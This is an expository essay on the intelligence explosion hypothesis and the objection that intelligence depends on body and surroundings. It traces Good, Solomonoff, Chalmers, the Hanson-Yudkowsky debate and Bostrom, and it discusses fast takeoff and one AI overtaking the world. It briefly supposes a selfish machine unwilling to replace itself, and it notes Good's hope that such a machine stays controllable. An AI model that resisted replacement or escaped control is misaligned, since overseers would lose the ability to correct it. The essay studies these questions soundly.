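# The intelligence explosion hypothesis and the objection that intelligence is not a property of a brain alone

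## The argument of 1965 and what it assumes intelligence is

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the claim that once a machine is good enough at designing machines, it will design a better one, which will design a better one still, and after enough rounds machine intelligence will far exceed human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, named the hypothesis and gave it its best-known form in 1965. Researchers now call this process of AI repeatedly improving AI "recursive self-improvement."

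Some critics deny that a machine could think at all, while others grant that it could but dispute the argument's assumption about intelligence. This assumption, the isolated-brain view, is that intelligence is a quantity located in a brain or a program, and that an engineer can raise it by changing that part alone. François Chollet, an AI researcher and the most prominent of these latter critics, argues that a brain, a body and an environment produce intelligent behaviour together, so a better brain on its own may achieve little more than the old one. He draws on situated intelligence, a much older idea that philosophers, psychologists and roboticists had developed since the 1960s.

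For decades neither side had much to measure, but AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives several examples: AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code of new models, and run experiments to improve existing ones. This makes it worth asking exactly what Good claimed and what he assumed.

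### Good's argument, step by step

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a very high bar. A program that out-thought every mathematician and every chess player but wrote worse novels than the best novelist would fail to clear it. The argument that follows the definition takes up only a few lines, and one can set it out like this:

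1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

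Writers who quote the passage often leave out the proviso. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, quotes Good in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) but ends the quotation just before it. Good accepted both the claim and the proviso. He opened the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century.

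The third step has a gap. If the machine surpasses us at design, it can design better machines than we can, but it does not follow that it can design a machine better than itself. We can close the gap by supposing that people built the first ultraintelligent machine at the limit of their ability, since a better designer could then exceed that limit and build a better machine. This assumption is reasonable, but it guarantees only that each machine improves on the last, not by how much. The improvements could keep shrinking, as in the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which rises forever without reaching 2.

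So "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the same word in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They point out that an explosion need not follow if good ideas become harder to find, or if some input other than intelligence runs short.

### What Good left unstated

To get from a better machine to an explosion, Good needs at least five further premises:

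1. Intelligence comes in degrees, so that one can order machines from less intelligent to more.
2. It sits in the machine, and changing the machine is enough to raise it.
3. More intelligence brings proportionally more skill at designing intelligent machines.
4. The machines can repeat the step, round after round.
5. The surroundings keep pace: chips, electricity, data, experiments and whatever else a design project consumes do not hold it up.

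Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had given an earlier version of the argument in which several of these assumptions are easier to see. He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

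Good is in a stronger position on the first premise than many who took up his argument, because his definition needs no common scale for mathematics and novels. A machine that beats everyone at everything ranks higher however those abilities are weighted. But the definition gives no way to rank that machine's successors if one designs better chips and another proves better theorems.

Good's estimate of the machine's cost reflects the second premise, because he priced intelligence by the component. He based the estimate on the human cortex, with its ten billion neurons and perhaps a hundred branches on each, and allowed that the figure might be too high because electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons. Yet he also wrote of "latent" intelligence, and he expected people to train the machine much as they train a baby, by demonstration, reinforcement and conversation.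 His account therefore includes the environment as a source of training, but he did not ask whether each more intelligent generation of machines would need a richer training environment than the one before.

The philosopher David Chalmers later named the third premise the proportionality thesis. It is easy to confuse with Good's remark about the baby Newton, which concerns how cheaply intelligence can be bought and leaves open what that intelligence can do. The premise is also stronger than Good strictly requires. If every round added the same fixed amount, machines would still eventually pass any given level, but they would take much longer, and the process would hardly count as an explosion.

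Ord singles out repetition as an implicit premise of Good's argument. The first system must make a second, the second must make a third, and each must be better at AI research than its maker. In 1962 Good considered two ways this chain could break. A selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one, in which case he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. There might also be a ceiling, because a brain with too many neurons could have problems of organisation, as firms and countries do when they grow too large. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed, but gave little support for this view.

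The fifth premise drew an immediate reply. An editor of the volume added a note beneath the 1962 essay, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very capable machine would need a very long time to make headway. Human scientists might even keep an advantage over it, since they could take clues from experiences that no one can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, which now looks like a weak choice, but the short note contained two objections that critics would develop over the next sixty years. The first is that some processes in the world take a long time however fast one thinks, and the second is that having a body may be a source of knowledge.

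### What counts as an explosion

People who disagree about whether there will be an explosion often have different curves in mind. Let A stand for a machine's capability on some scale, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on how large it already is. Economists commonly write this as

dA/dt = k·A^r

where k sets the pace and r sets how strongly present capability feeds into further growth. If r is 0 there is no feedback, A gains the same amount every year, and growth is linear. If r is 1, A gains the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate at which it grows, so the doublings come faster and faster, and the equation yields an infinite value at a finite date. Ord calls any growth of this last sort singular. In the table all three curves start from 1 and start out growing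 by 0.1 a year; the singular one has r = 2.

| Year | Linear (r = 0) | Exponential (r = 1) | Singular (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

At year 5 the curves are still close together, and with noisy measurements one could easily mistake one for another. There are also curves between the last two columns. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after, and so on. Ord shows that it will overtake every exponential and still be finite at every date. A growth rate that keeps rising therefore does not prove that the singular equation applies.

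Good probably had none of these curves in mind. In a note to the 1962 essay, he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had ever happened in any science, a description that fits several of the curves. Yudkowsky also defines the term by comparison, in his case with human experience. He distinguishes three outcomes according to what a machine gains when it invests its intelligence in improving itself. If the gains shrink quickly, he calls the result a "fizzle". If they resemble those of the world economy, he calls it a "combustion", in which growth moves gradually to a faster exponential and people have some chance to react. He keeps "explosion" for growth sharply above anything that human societies have managed. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as capability going to infinity in finite time, which happens only in the last column of the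 table. Chollet describes the idea he rejects as exponentially increasing intelligence.

With definitions this far apart, the two sides can easily end up arguing about different claims. A proof that AI progress will never be faster than exponential would rule out an explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' sense but not in Good's, because exponential growth can be as fast as one likes. A quantity that doubled every week, for example, would be about 4.5 quadrillion times as large after a year. Proving that nothing physical becomes infinite would not help a critic much either. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. Those who use singular equations expect them to fit for a while and then fail as some limit takes effect.

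Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the choice of scale. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of roughly ten to one. If a program gained 400 points every decade, its rating would grow linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent would grow tenfold each decade, which is exponential. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord notes that it is often unclear which scale is the natural one, or whether there is a fact of the matter. Singular growth is an exception, because it is singular on both of these scales. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

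Speed relative to people is the sense that matters for catastrophic risk. A fast explosion would leave little time to notice and correct errors. In Ord's account, larger jumps from one model to the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. If the first ultraintelligent machine were less docile than Good hoped, people might not be able to try again.

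### Three objections that come apart

Critics of the argument make three different complaints, and often make two of them together. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says that intelligence emerges from brain, body and environment, unlike the height of a building, which one can consider in isolation. He then says that improving one part of such a system always leads to a new bottleneck somewhere else. The first claim is about what intelligence is and the second is about what limits its results, and either could be true without the other.

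The measurement objection is that there is no single quantity of intelligence to increase. One program might prove theorems better than another, which writes better novels, even if each is complete in itself and has all the computing power it can use. There may then be no fact about which is more intelligent, for reasons unrelated to bodies or shortages. This is a problem for anyone who draws intelligence as one line on a graph. It is less damaging to the feedback loop, which requires only that machines get better at improving machines. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities useful for AI research from the broad ones the rest of the economy depends on, and show that the narrow kind could accelerate while the broad kind did not. Good's conclusion would then be partly wrong, since machines would far surpass people at only some things.

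According to the situated-intelligence objection, intelligence may be measurable, but Good has put it in the wrong place. Most people can multiply two eight-digit numbers with pencil and paper, but few can do it in their heads. One can score this skill on a single scale, as correct answers per hour, and paper is so cheap that no one runs short of it. Even so, the skill belongs to the person and the paper together, and someone trying to improve it by working on the brain alone would be working on only one part of what does the multiplying.

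The bottleneck objection accepts Good's view that intelligence is a quantity inside the machine and that it increases, but holds that other inputs cap what it can achieve. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits the output however much the others grow. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and several uses of computing power as candidates. If each new AI system takes three months of thought to design and three months of computing to train, making the thought instantaneous would only double the speed of progress, because each round would still take three months. Ord calls the time one round takes the generation time, and shows that singular growth is impossible if this time cannot fall below some minimum. Growth could still become exponential, perhaps very fast, if each round multiplied capability by the same factor, and Good's hypothesis requires no more than that.

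The complaints are separate, so answering one does not answer the others. If everyone agreed on a single scale of intelligence, the paper would still be part of the multiplication and the training run would still take three months. If cheaper computing cut training to a minute, that would not help anyone rank the theorem-prover against the novelist. And if intelligence does sit in the machine, as Good supposed, training the machine's successor would still take time.

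## How the argument was made precise, 1985 to 2014

Good did not say how long each machine would take to design the next, or how much better the next would be. Twenty years later, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff quantified the process in a paper that measures progress by counting researchers. His approach therefore hardly needs a definition of intelligence.

### Researchers who run on their own product

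Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began with the cost of computing, which was halving about every four years. At most several thousand scientists and engineers were responsible for this. Suppose that machines with the ability of a human computer scientist now join them. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, the halving takes two years instead of four. Cheaper computing then buys more machine researchers, who bring the cost down faster still. In slightly altered notation, his two equations are

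dc/dt = s·x

d(ln x)/dt = b·c

Here c is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The rate of spending on machine researchers is s, and s = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as many machine researchers as there are human ones. The constant b is about 0.173, which makes a community of size 1 double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives

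dc/dt = s + b·(c² − 1)/2

Because c appears squared, growth is singular, as in the last column of the earlier table. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if s is 1, after 11.1 years if s is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if s is 0.01. (An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Cutting the spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because machine researchers soon do most of the research that lowers their own cost.

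To estimate dates, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars that year and would cost 100 million forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point corresponds to s = 0.1, which puts the infinity about eleven years later. He did not expect an actual infinity, but he thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold in those eleven years.

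A simpler version of the argument has become better known. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes it from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 and later marked as obsolete. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one year by the calendar, the two after that take half a year, and so on:

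2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After 3.996 years, ten doublings are complete and the researchers run 1,024 times as fast as at the start. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because the researchers could still have the same kinds of thoughts, only faster. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence would exceed any finite level within the four years.

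The series works only if every doubling requires the same amount of thought and nothing else. If each doubling also required six months in a chip factory, the steps would last 2.5 years, 1.5 years, 1 year, 9 months and so on. No step would be shorter than six months, so there would be no infinity at year four or any other date. Solomonoff holds the same things fixed. In his equations, doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which costs fall, and good ideas never become harder to find. He recognized that the continued fall in cost was the critical assumption. He wrote that several technologies then in sight could keep costs falling for a while, but that for those still undiscovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

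Yudkowsky came to doubt that faster computers alone would do much. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what would happen if the chip maker Intel's engineers had computers from a decade in the future. He guessed that a doubling would take them seventeen months instead of eighteen, because computing power was not what limited their progress. Solomonoff's case is slightly different because his engineers run on the chips, so they would think faster as well as calculate faster, but they would still have to wait for the factory.

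In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that one machine with the capacity of many scientists would achieve far more than that many separate scientists, who can share ideas only through speech and writing. He offered this as a reason to expect faster progress. It also means that a research community's achievements depend on the connections between its members, which his c does not include.

Solomonoff's loop needs machines of roughly human ability before it can start. Yudkowsky dropped that requirement around 2000 with the idea of a "seed AI", a program that may begin well below human level but understands its own code well enough to keep rewriting it. Chalmers accepts that an explosion could in principle begin this way. Early attempts at self-improvement were discouraging. Solomonoff reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, one of the first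 AI programs, to improve its own methods, and that Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had succeeded in several fields, had not devised good rules of thumb for itself. Those failures are weak evidence about later machines. But seed AI relies more heavily on the isolated-brain view than any other version of the argument, because the program works on itself.

### A formula for intelligence

Speed is easy to measure, but "10 per cent more intelligent" means nothing without a scale. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) first requires any version of the hypothesis to specify the quantity that is supposed to grow. The machine learning theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had offered the most exact candidate in 2007, which they called universal intelligence. Roughly, it measures how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments.

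In their set-up an agent receives an observation and a reward from its environment, chooses an action, receives another observation and reward, and continues in this way. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy: the rule that fixes how it acts after any possible history of observations, rewards and actions.
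- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, a standard measure of complexity.
- Υ, a capital upsilon, is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight with every extra bit in its shortest description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent therefore gains most by doing well in simple environments, and gains a little from every other environment where it can earn reward. The score cannot be computed in practice, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment.

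This definition takes the environment into account by scoring an agent on how well it does in the worlds where it acts. An agent that does brilliantly in one world and badly in all the others scores poorly. But the sum runs over all environments, so once the weights are fixed, the resulting number depends only on the agent. When a person multiplies with pencil and paper, for example, the paper is part of the environment μ. The person collects the reward in worlds that contain paper and misses it in worlds that do not, and the whole total counts as the person's score.

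The agent is also isolated in a more literal way, because its policy is a mathematical rule that nothing in the environment has to compute. The policy takes no time or memory, cannot break, and does not slow down when the environment runs short of electricity. The agent also cannot change this rule. It can learn, because its actions depend on its history, but the rule by which it learns stays the same forever. This makes it awkward to use Υ as the quantity that grows in an intelligence explosion. In an explosion, a machine working inside the world replaces its policy with a better one, but in this framework the machine is outside the world and its policy is fixed.

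In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a revised definition in which the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its computing time and memory. A slow program may lose to a faster one because the environment changes while it runs, and the same program can succeed in one environment and fail in another that gives it less memory. This comes much closer to what critics of the isolated-brain view ask for. But Orseau and Ring still define the most intelligent agent as the best program of limited length to place in the environment, so the designer varies only the program.

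Jan Leike and Hutter himself found a different problem in 2015. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the programs. Switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for many purposes but matters a great deal here. Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable policy, however foolish, one can choose a reference machine on which its score comes as close as one likes to the highest that any agent gets. Such a machine gives very short programs to worlds in which reward stops forever as soon as the agent departs from that policy. These machines are contrived, and most people would reject them, but the formula gives no grounds for doing so. The judgement about which worlds matter therefore has to come from outside the formula.

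In their 2019 paper *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote that much of the theory of rational agents rests on the same separation. They contrasted a video game player, who sits outside the game, with an agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. The agent is smaller than her world, so she cannot carry a complete model of it, and she is made of parts that can fail or work against her. One of the problems they described arises directly from the intelligence explosion. If the agent builds a successor more intelligent than herself, she cannot predict what it will do, yet she needs some reason to trust it with her goals. Demski and Garrabrant did not claim to have solved this problem. They also did not argue that machines cannot improve themselves, and engineers might be able to build such machines without a theory.

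### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers began by assuming that one can measure intelligence, and asked what else the argument needs. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

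1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will arrive within a few centuries.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument, and his timescales are far more cautious than those of most earlier believers in an explosion. He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could eventually emulate, and that if blind evolution produced human-level intelligence, people should be able to as well. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method that they can then extend. Engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, for example, whereas human reproduction is not an extendible method, because getting better at sex does not produce more intelligent children.

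The third premise, the explosion itself, rests on the proportionality thesis, that design ability grows at least in step with intelligence. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and shows how it might fail. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker might build one only 5 per cent better than itself, which builds one 2.5 per cent better, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain over the first maker would be about 21 per cent.

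Chalmers offers little argument against this possibility. He points out that a modest difference in ability let Alan Turing design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But the thesis requires a designer to produce a better designer than itself, and Turing's computers designed nothing. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) answered 26 commentaries on his paper and regretted that none had concentrated on the thesis, on which he thought the success of his argument might largely depend.

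The phrase "absent defeaters" also limits the argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It may be a motive, as when people or machines decide not to build a successor, or a circumstance, such as a war. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. He also counted shortages of resources as defeaters, though he admitted in a footnote that they might equally show that the capacity was never there. The distinction matters for the bottleneck objection. If a shortage of chips is a defeater, someone who expects one can accept the whole argument and still expect no explosion, but if it shows a lack of capacity, it refutes the third premise.

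### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers then restated the argument without assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence, using two capacities, G and H, instead. G is self-amplifying, meaning that we can create a system with more of it than we have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. His example of G is programming ability. H is something we care about, such as the ability to do science, and a large enough increase in G always raises it.

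Suppose that the best system people can make has δ times as much G as they do, where δ is greater than 1. By self-amplification, that system can make one with at least δ times its own G. After n rounds, G has grown by a factor of at least δ to the power n. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds. Chalmers notes that the argument needs only one type of system to amplify itself for as many rounds as the increase requires.

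Chalmers defines G as a capacity that explodes, but he says openly that the existence of such a capacity is a premise, which anyone may deny. In that respect, he does not hide the conclusion inside the definition. The premise was easy to overlook when the argument used the word "intelligence", since most people already believe in intelligence and may not notice that they are also accepting proportionality. Defining G this way also answers the measurement objection, since programming ability could amplify itself without any single scale of intelligence.

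A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences used a parallel argument to show how much depends on the premise. A superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach still better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the pupils' brains would eventually make the gains shrink. This seems right, but it rests on experience of teachers and pupils, and in 2012 there was no comparable experience of machines designing machines.

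The step from G to H is weaker than it looks, because Chalmers requires only that for every level of H, some level of G guarantees it. That condition holds even if H rises by one point each time G multiplies by ten, so G could explode while H rose at a constant rate. A blog post from Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) describes this pattern in chess programs, which gained rating points at a nearly constant rate for more than thirty years while their computing power and the performance of their algorithms grew exponentially. Chess ratings can also be converted to odds of winning, which turns the straight line into an exponential. Whether H "explodes" therefore depends on the choice of scale, which Chalmers's condition does not specify.

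His formal version also treats intelligence as a property of an isolated brain. G is a function from cognitive systems to numbers, so each system has the same G wherever it is. But the ability to create a better programmer may depend on the available chips, data and colleagues as well as on the programmer. If these are held fixed, the claim is that ever better programmers can go on producing better ones with the same chips, which is much harder to believe. One could legitimately count the laboratory as part of the system instead, but then the whole laboratory must reproduce and improve, and rewriting its software improves only one part of it.

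Chalmers had argued with the philosopher Andy Clark in 1998 that a person's surroundings can be part of the person's mind, and in 2010 he listed richer surroundings as one possible path to AI+. When the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and others objected that intelligence needs a body or a culture, he answered that engineers could build these in, by giving the AI a robotic body and intelligent company, or by simulating its physical and cultural environment along with its brain. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine could never reach human level. It gives weaker support to the third premise, because the surroundings that suffice for a first machine may not suffice for its tenth successor, and someone would have to improve them too.

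### One workshop or a whole economy

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the hypothesis in a long exchange of blog posts. Their main question was whether the capacity that grows belongs to one system or to many. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve its system so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, while Hanson expected improvements to come from many places and to spread. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book; "foom" is slang for a sudden, local explosion.

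Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and he thought history was discouraging. Sets of tools do sometimes improve one another quickly, but these bursts of improvement usually subside, and no more than three had ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

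Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. He had been right about what was coming, but his tools had not made his own team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

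Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round or changes its own structure. By that standard Engelbart's loop was weak, because a mouse helps an engineer a little but leaves the engineer's brain unchanged, whereas an AI that improved its own design would improve the designer itself. *Why AI may not foom* notes that he repeatedly compared this to a nuclear chain reaction during the debate. The reaction in a pile of uranium dies down if each split atom splits slightly less than one other on average, and runs away if it splits slightly more. Hanson said he still did not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

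Engelbart's failure is consistent with both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's. If Hanson is right, the team failed because it was cut off from the thousands of insights it needed, and if Yudkowsky is right, it failed because the brains of the people using the tools never improved. The two men disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky gave most weight to architecture, the basic design by which a mind learns and reasons, which one team might get right before anyone else. Hanson gave most weight to content, the particular knowledge and methods a mind accumulates. In the debate he defended Cyc, Lenat's later project of entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought a useful mind must above all know a great deal. Such content is expensive to gather and easy to trade, so its benefits spread across an economy.

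One can try to separate the two by definition. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) calls one system more intelligent than another only if, given the same starting knowledge and computing budget, it proposes hypotheses that pass their tests more often. He then models intelligence as the chance that a system picks the best available hypothesis instead of one at random. A system that always picks the best can be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time, however difficult the field. But this limit comes as much from the model's assumptions as from the world. In the model, the chance of picking the best hypothesis cannot exceed 1, every test takes the same time whoever runs it, and no system can think of a quicker test or a hypothesis outside the pool. Yudkowsky would expect a superior architecture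 to do both.

Hanson's position overlaps with the situated-intelligence objection because he also looks for the source of power outside the single mind, but his conclusion is much milder. Humans, farming and industry had each brought a faster mode of growth, and he was willing to consider that machines would bring another. If thousands of firms exchanged improvements, machine intelligence as a whole could still far exceed ours without any single machine being in control. That outcome would be consistent with Good's hypothesis but would remove much of the support for Yudkowsky's fear of one AI taking over.

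### Bostrom's ratio

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments to a wide readership in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He summed up the dynamics in one expression:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving a system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom thought optimisation power would rise steeply as a project neared success, first because people would invest more and then because the machine would contribute more than they did. Recalcitrance might be low, since a program that had just learned to read well could absorb a vast stock of human writing and so gain much of Hanson's content with little effort. He therefore took seriously what he called a fast takeoff, which, in a passage Luuk quotes,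 he placed within "minutes, hours, or days".

If recalcitrance is the effort needed for a unit of improvement, then effort divided by recalcitrance equals the rate of improvement by definition. The ratio therefore yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change. If the machine does all the design work and its effort is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead halves each time intelligence doubles, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in Solomonoff's equation, and becomes infinite in a finite time.

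The ratio can also represent every objection to Good's fifth premise, that the surroundings keep pace. Scarce chips, slow experiments, ideas that become harder to find, and an environment that offers the machine nothing new to learn all raise the denominator, recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it doubles whenever the machine's effort doubles, and intelligence grows linearly.

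## The case that minds depend on bodies and surroundings, from the 1960s on

In Bostrom's ratio, a machine's surroundings appear only as one of the things that slow it down. Writers in the tradition of situated intelligence, which Chollet later drew on, give surroundings a larger role, and some hold that bodies and surroundings are literally part of the mind. Most of these writers wanted to explain how people and animals cope with ordinary tasks, such as driving a car or crossing a cluttered room, and few were considering an intelligence explosion.

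### Drivers, robots and a ship's crew

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not work like the AI programs of his day, which applied explicit rules to explicit facts. He made this argument in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He and his brother Stuart later gave the example of a learner driver whose instructor says to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. On a steep hill this is bad advice. The instructor can add an exception for hills, but the learner must then judge which slopes count as hills, and a rule for judging slopes would need its own exceptions. An experienced driver hears the engine labouring and changes gear without consulting a rule. Dreyfus, who drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, thought that this ability depends on having a body that can feel how the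 car is going, and on growing up among people to whom some things matter and others do not.

The argument shows that following rules depends on an ability to apply them that is not itself a rule, but not that only a body can supply that ability. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to Mac Hack, an MIT program that examined thousands of positions, which no human player does, so a machine can evidently achieve a skilled result by a different method. Programs that learn from examples avoid the regress, since nobody writes their rules. Dreyfus replied in 1992 that such a program would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body much like theirs. Language models count against the strong form of this reply, because they learned to write and converse without a body. But they learned from an enormous amount of text written by people with bodies, so they are hardly examples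 of minds that managed without surroundings.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar position from engineering, and said that he had not got it from Heidegger. Earlier mobile robots built a model of the room, planned a route through it and then moved, by which time the model might be out of date. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, and in papers published in 1991 he described robots with no central model. He built them in layers, each connecting sensors to motors more or less directly. In one robot, the lowest layer prevented collisions, the next made the robot wander, and the one above that sent it towards distant places. Another of his laboratory's robots, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. The controller for Herbert's arm monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning, so it needed no message that the robot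 had reached a can. The hand closed when anything broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers.

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected in the same year that a robot like this can respond only to what its sensors pick up, so it cannot think about a can in the next room or plan for next week. That seems to be a limit of the method. Within that limit, though, Brooks had got useful behaviour from very simple controllers by using the environment in place of internal processing that other designers had built into their robots.

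The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins applied the same kind of analysis to a group of people. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he described how the crew of an American naval vessel found its position near land. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks through telescopic instruments and reported the bearings. A third wrote them down, and a fourth drew them as lines on a chart, which crossed at the ship's position. The team did this every few minutes, a pace no member could have kept up alone. Taking a fix every three minutes also lets navigators work out speed easily, because a ship's speed in knots is very nearly the number of yards it covers in that time divided by 100. A ship that covers 1,500 yards is making about 15 knots.

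Once, as the ship was coming into harbour, its gyrocompass failed, and the crew had to find each true bearing by adding four numbers. At first the two men at the chart table were slow and made mistakes. Over several dozen bearings they settled into a faster way of sharing the work, which on Hutchins's account neither of them had designed. Much of the team's improvement in navigation came from how the two men passed numbers to each other, so a test of either man's arithmetic would probably not have shown it.

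### Brains and changed bodies

If bodies matter this much, a brain might be of little use in any body but its own. Nobody can test this directly by moving a brain into a different body, though Chollet later imagined a human brain in the body of an octopus. Researchers have instead made smaller changes and observed how the brain responded.

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and, for three hours a day, put them in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten walked, and a mechanism driven by its movements carried the other along the same path, so that both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep drop under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while the ones that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held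 and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to develop visual skills.

Timidity is unlikely to explain why the carried kittens failed the cliff test. In a follow-up described in *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020), Held's group let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The same kitten then passed the test with the first eye and failed it with the second. Held found something similar in adults wearing prisms that shifted the scene sideways. They adjusted to the prisms by walking about, but not by travelling in a wheelchair, even when they controlled the wheelchair themselves.

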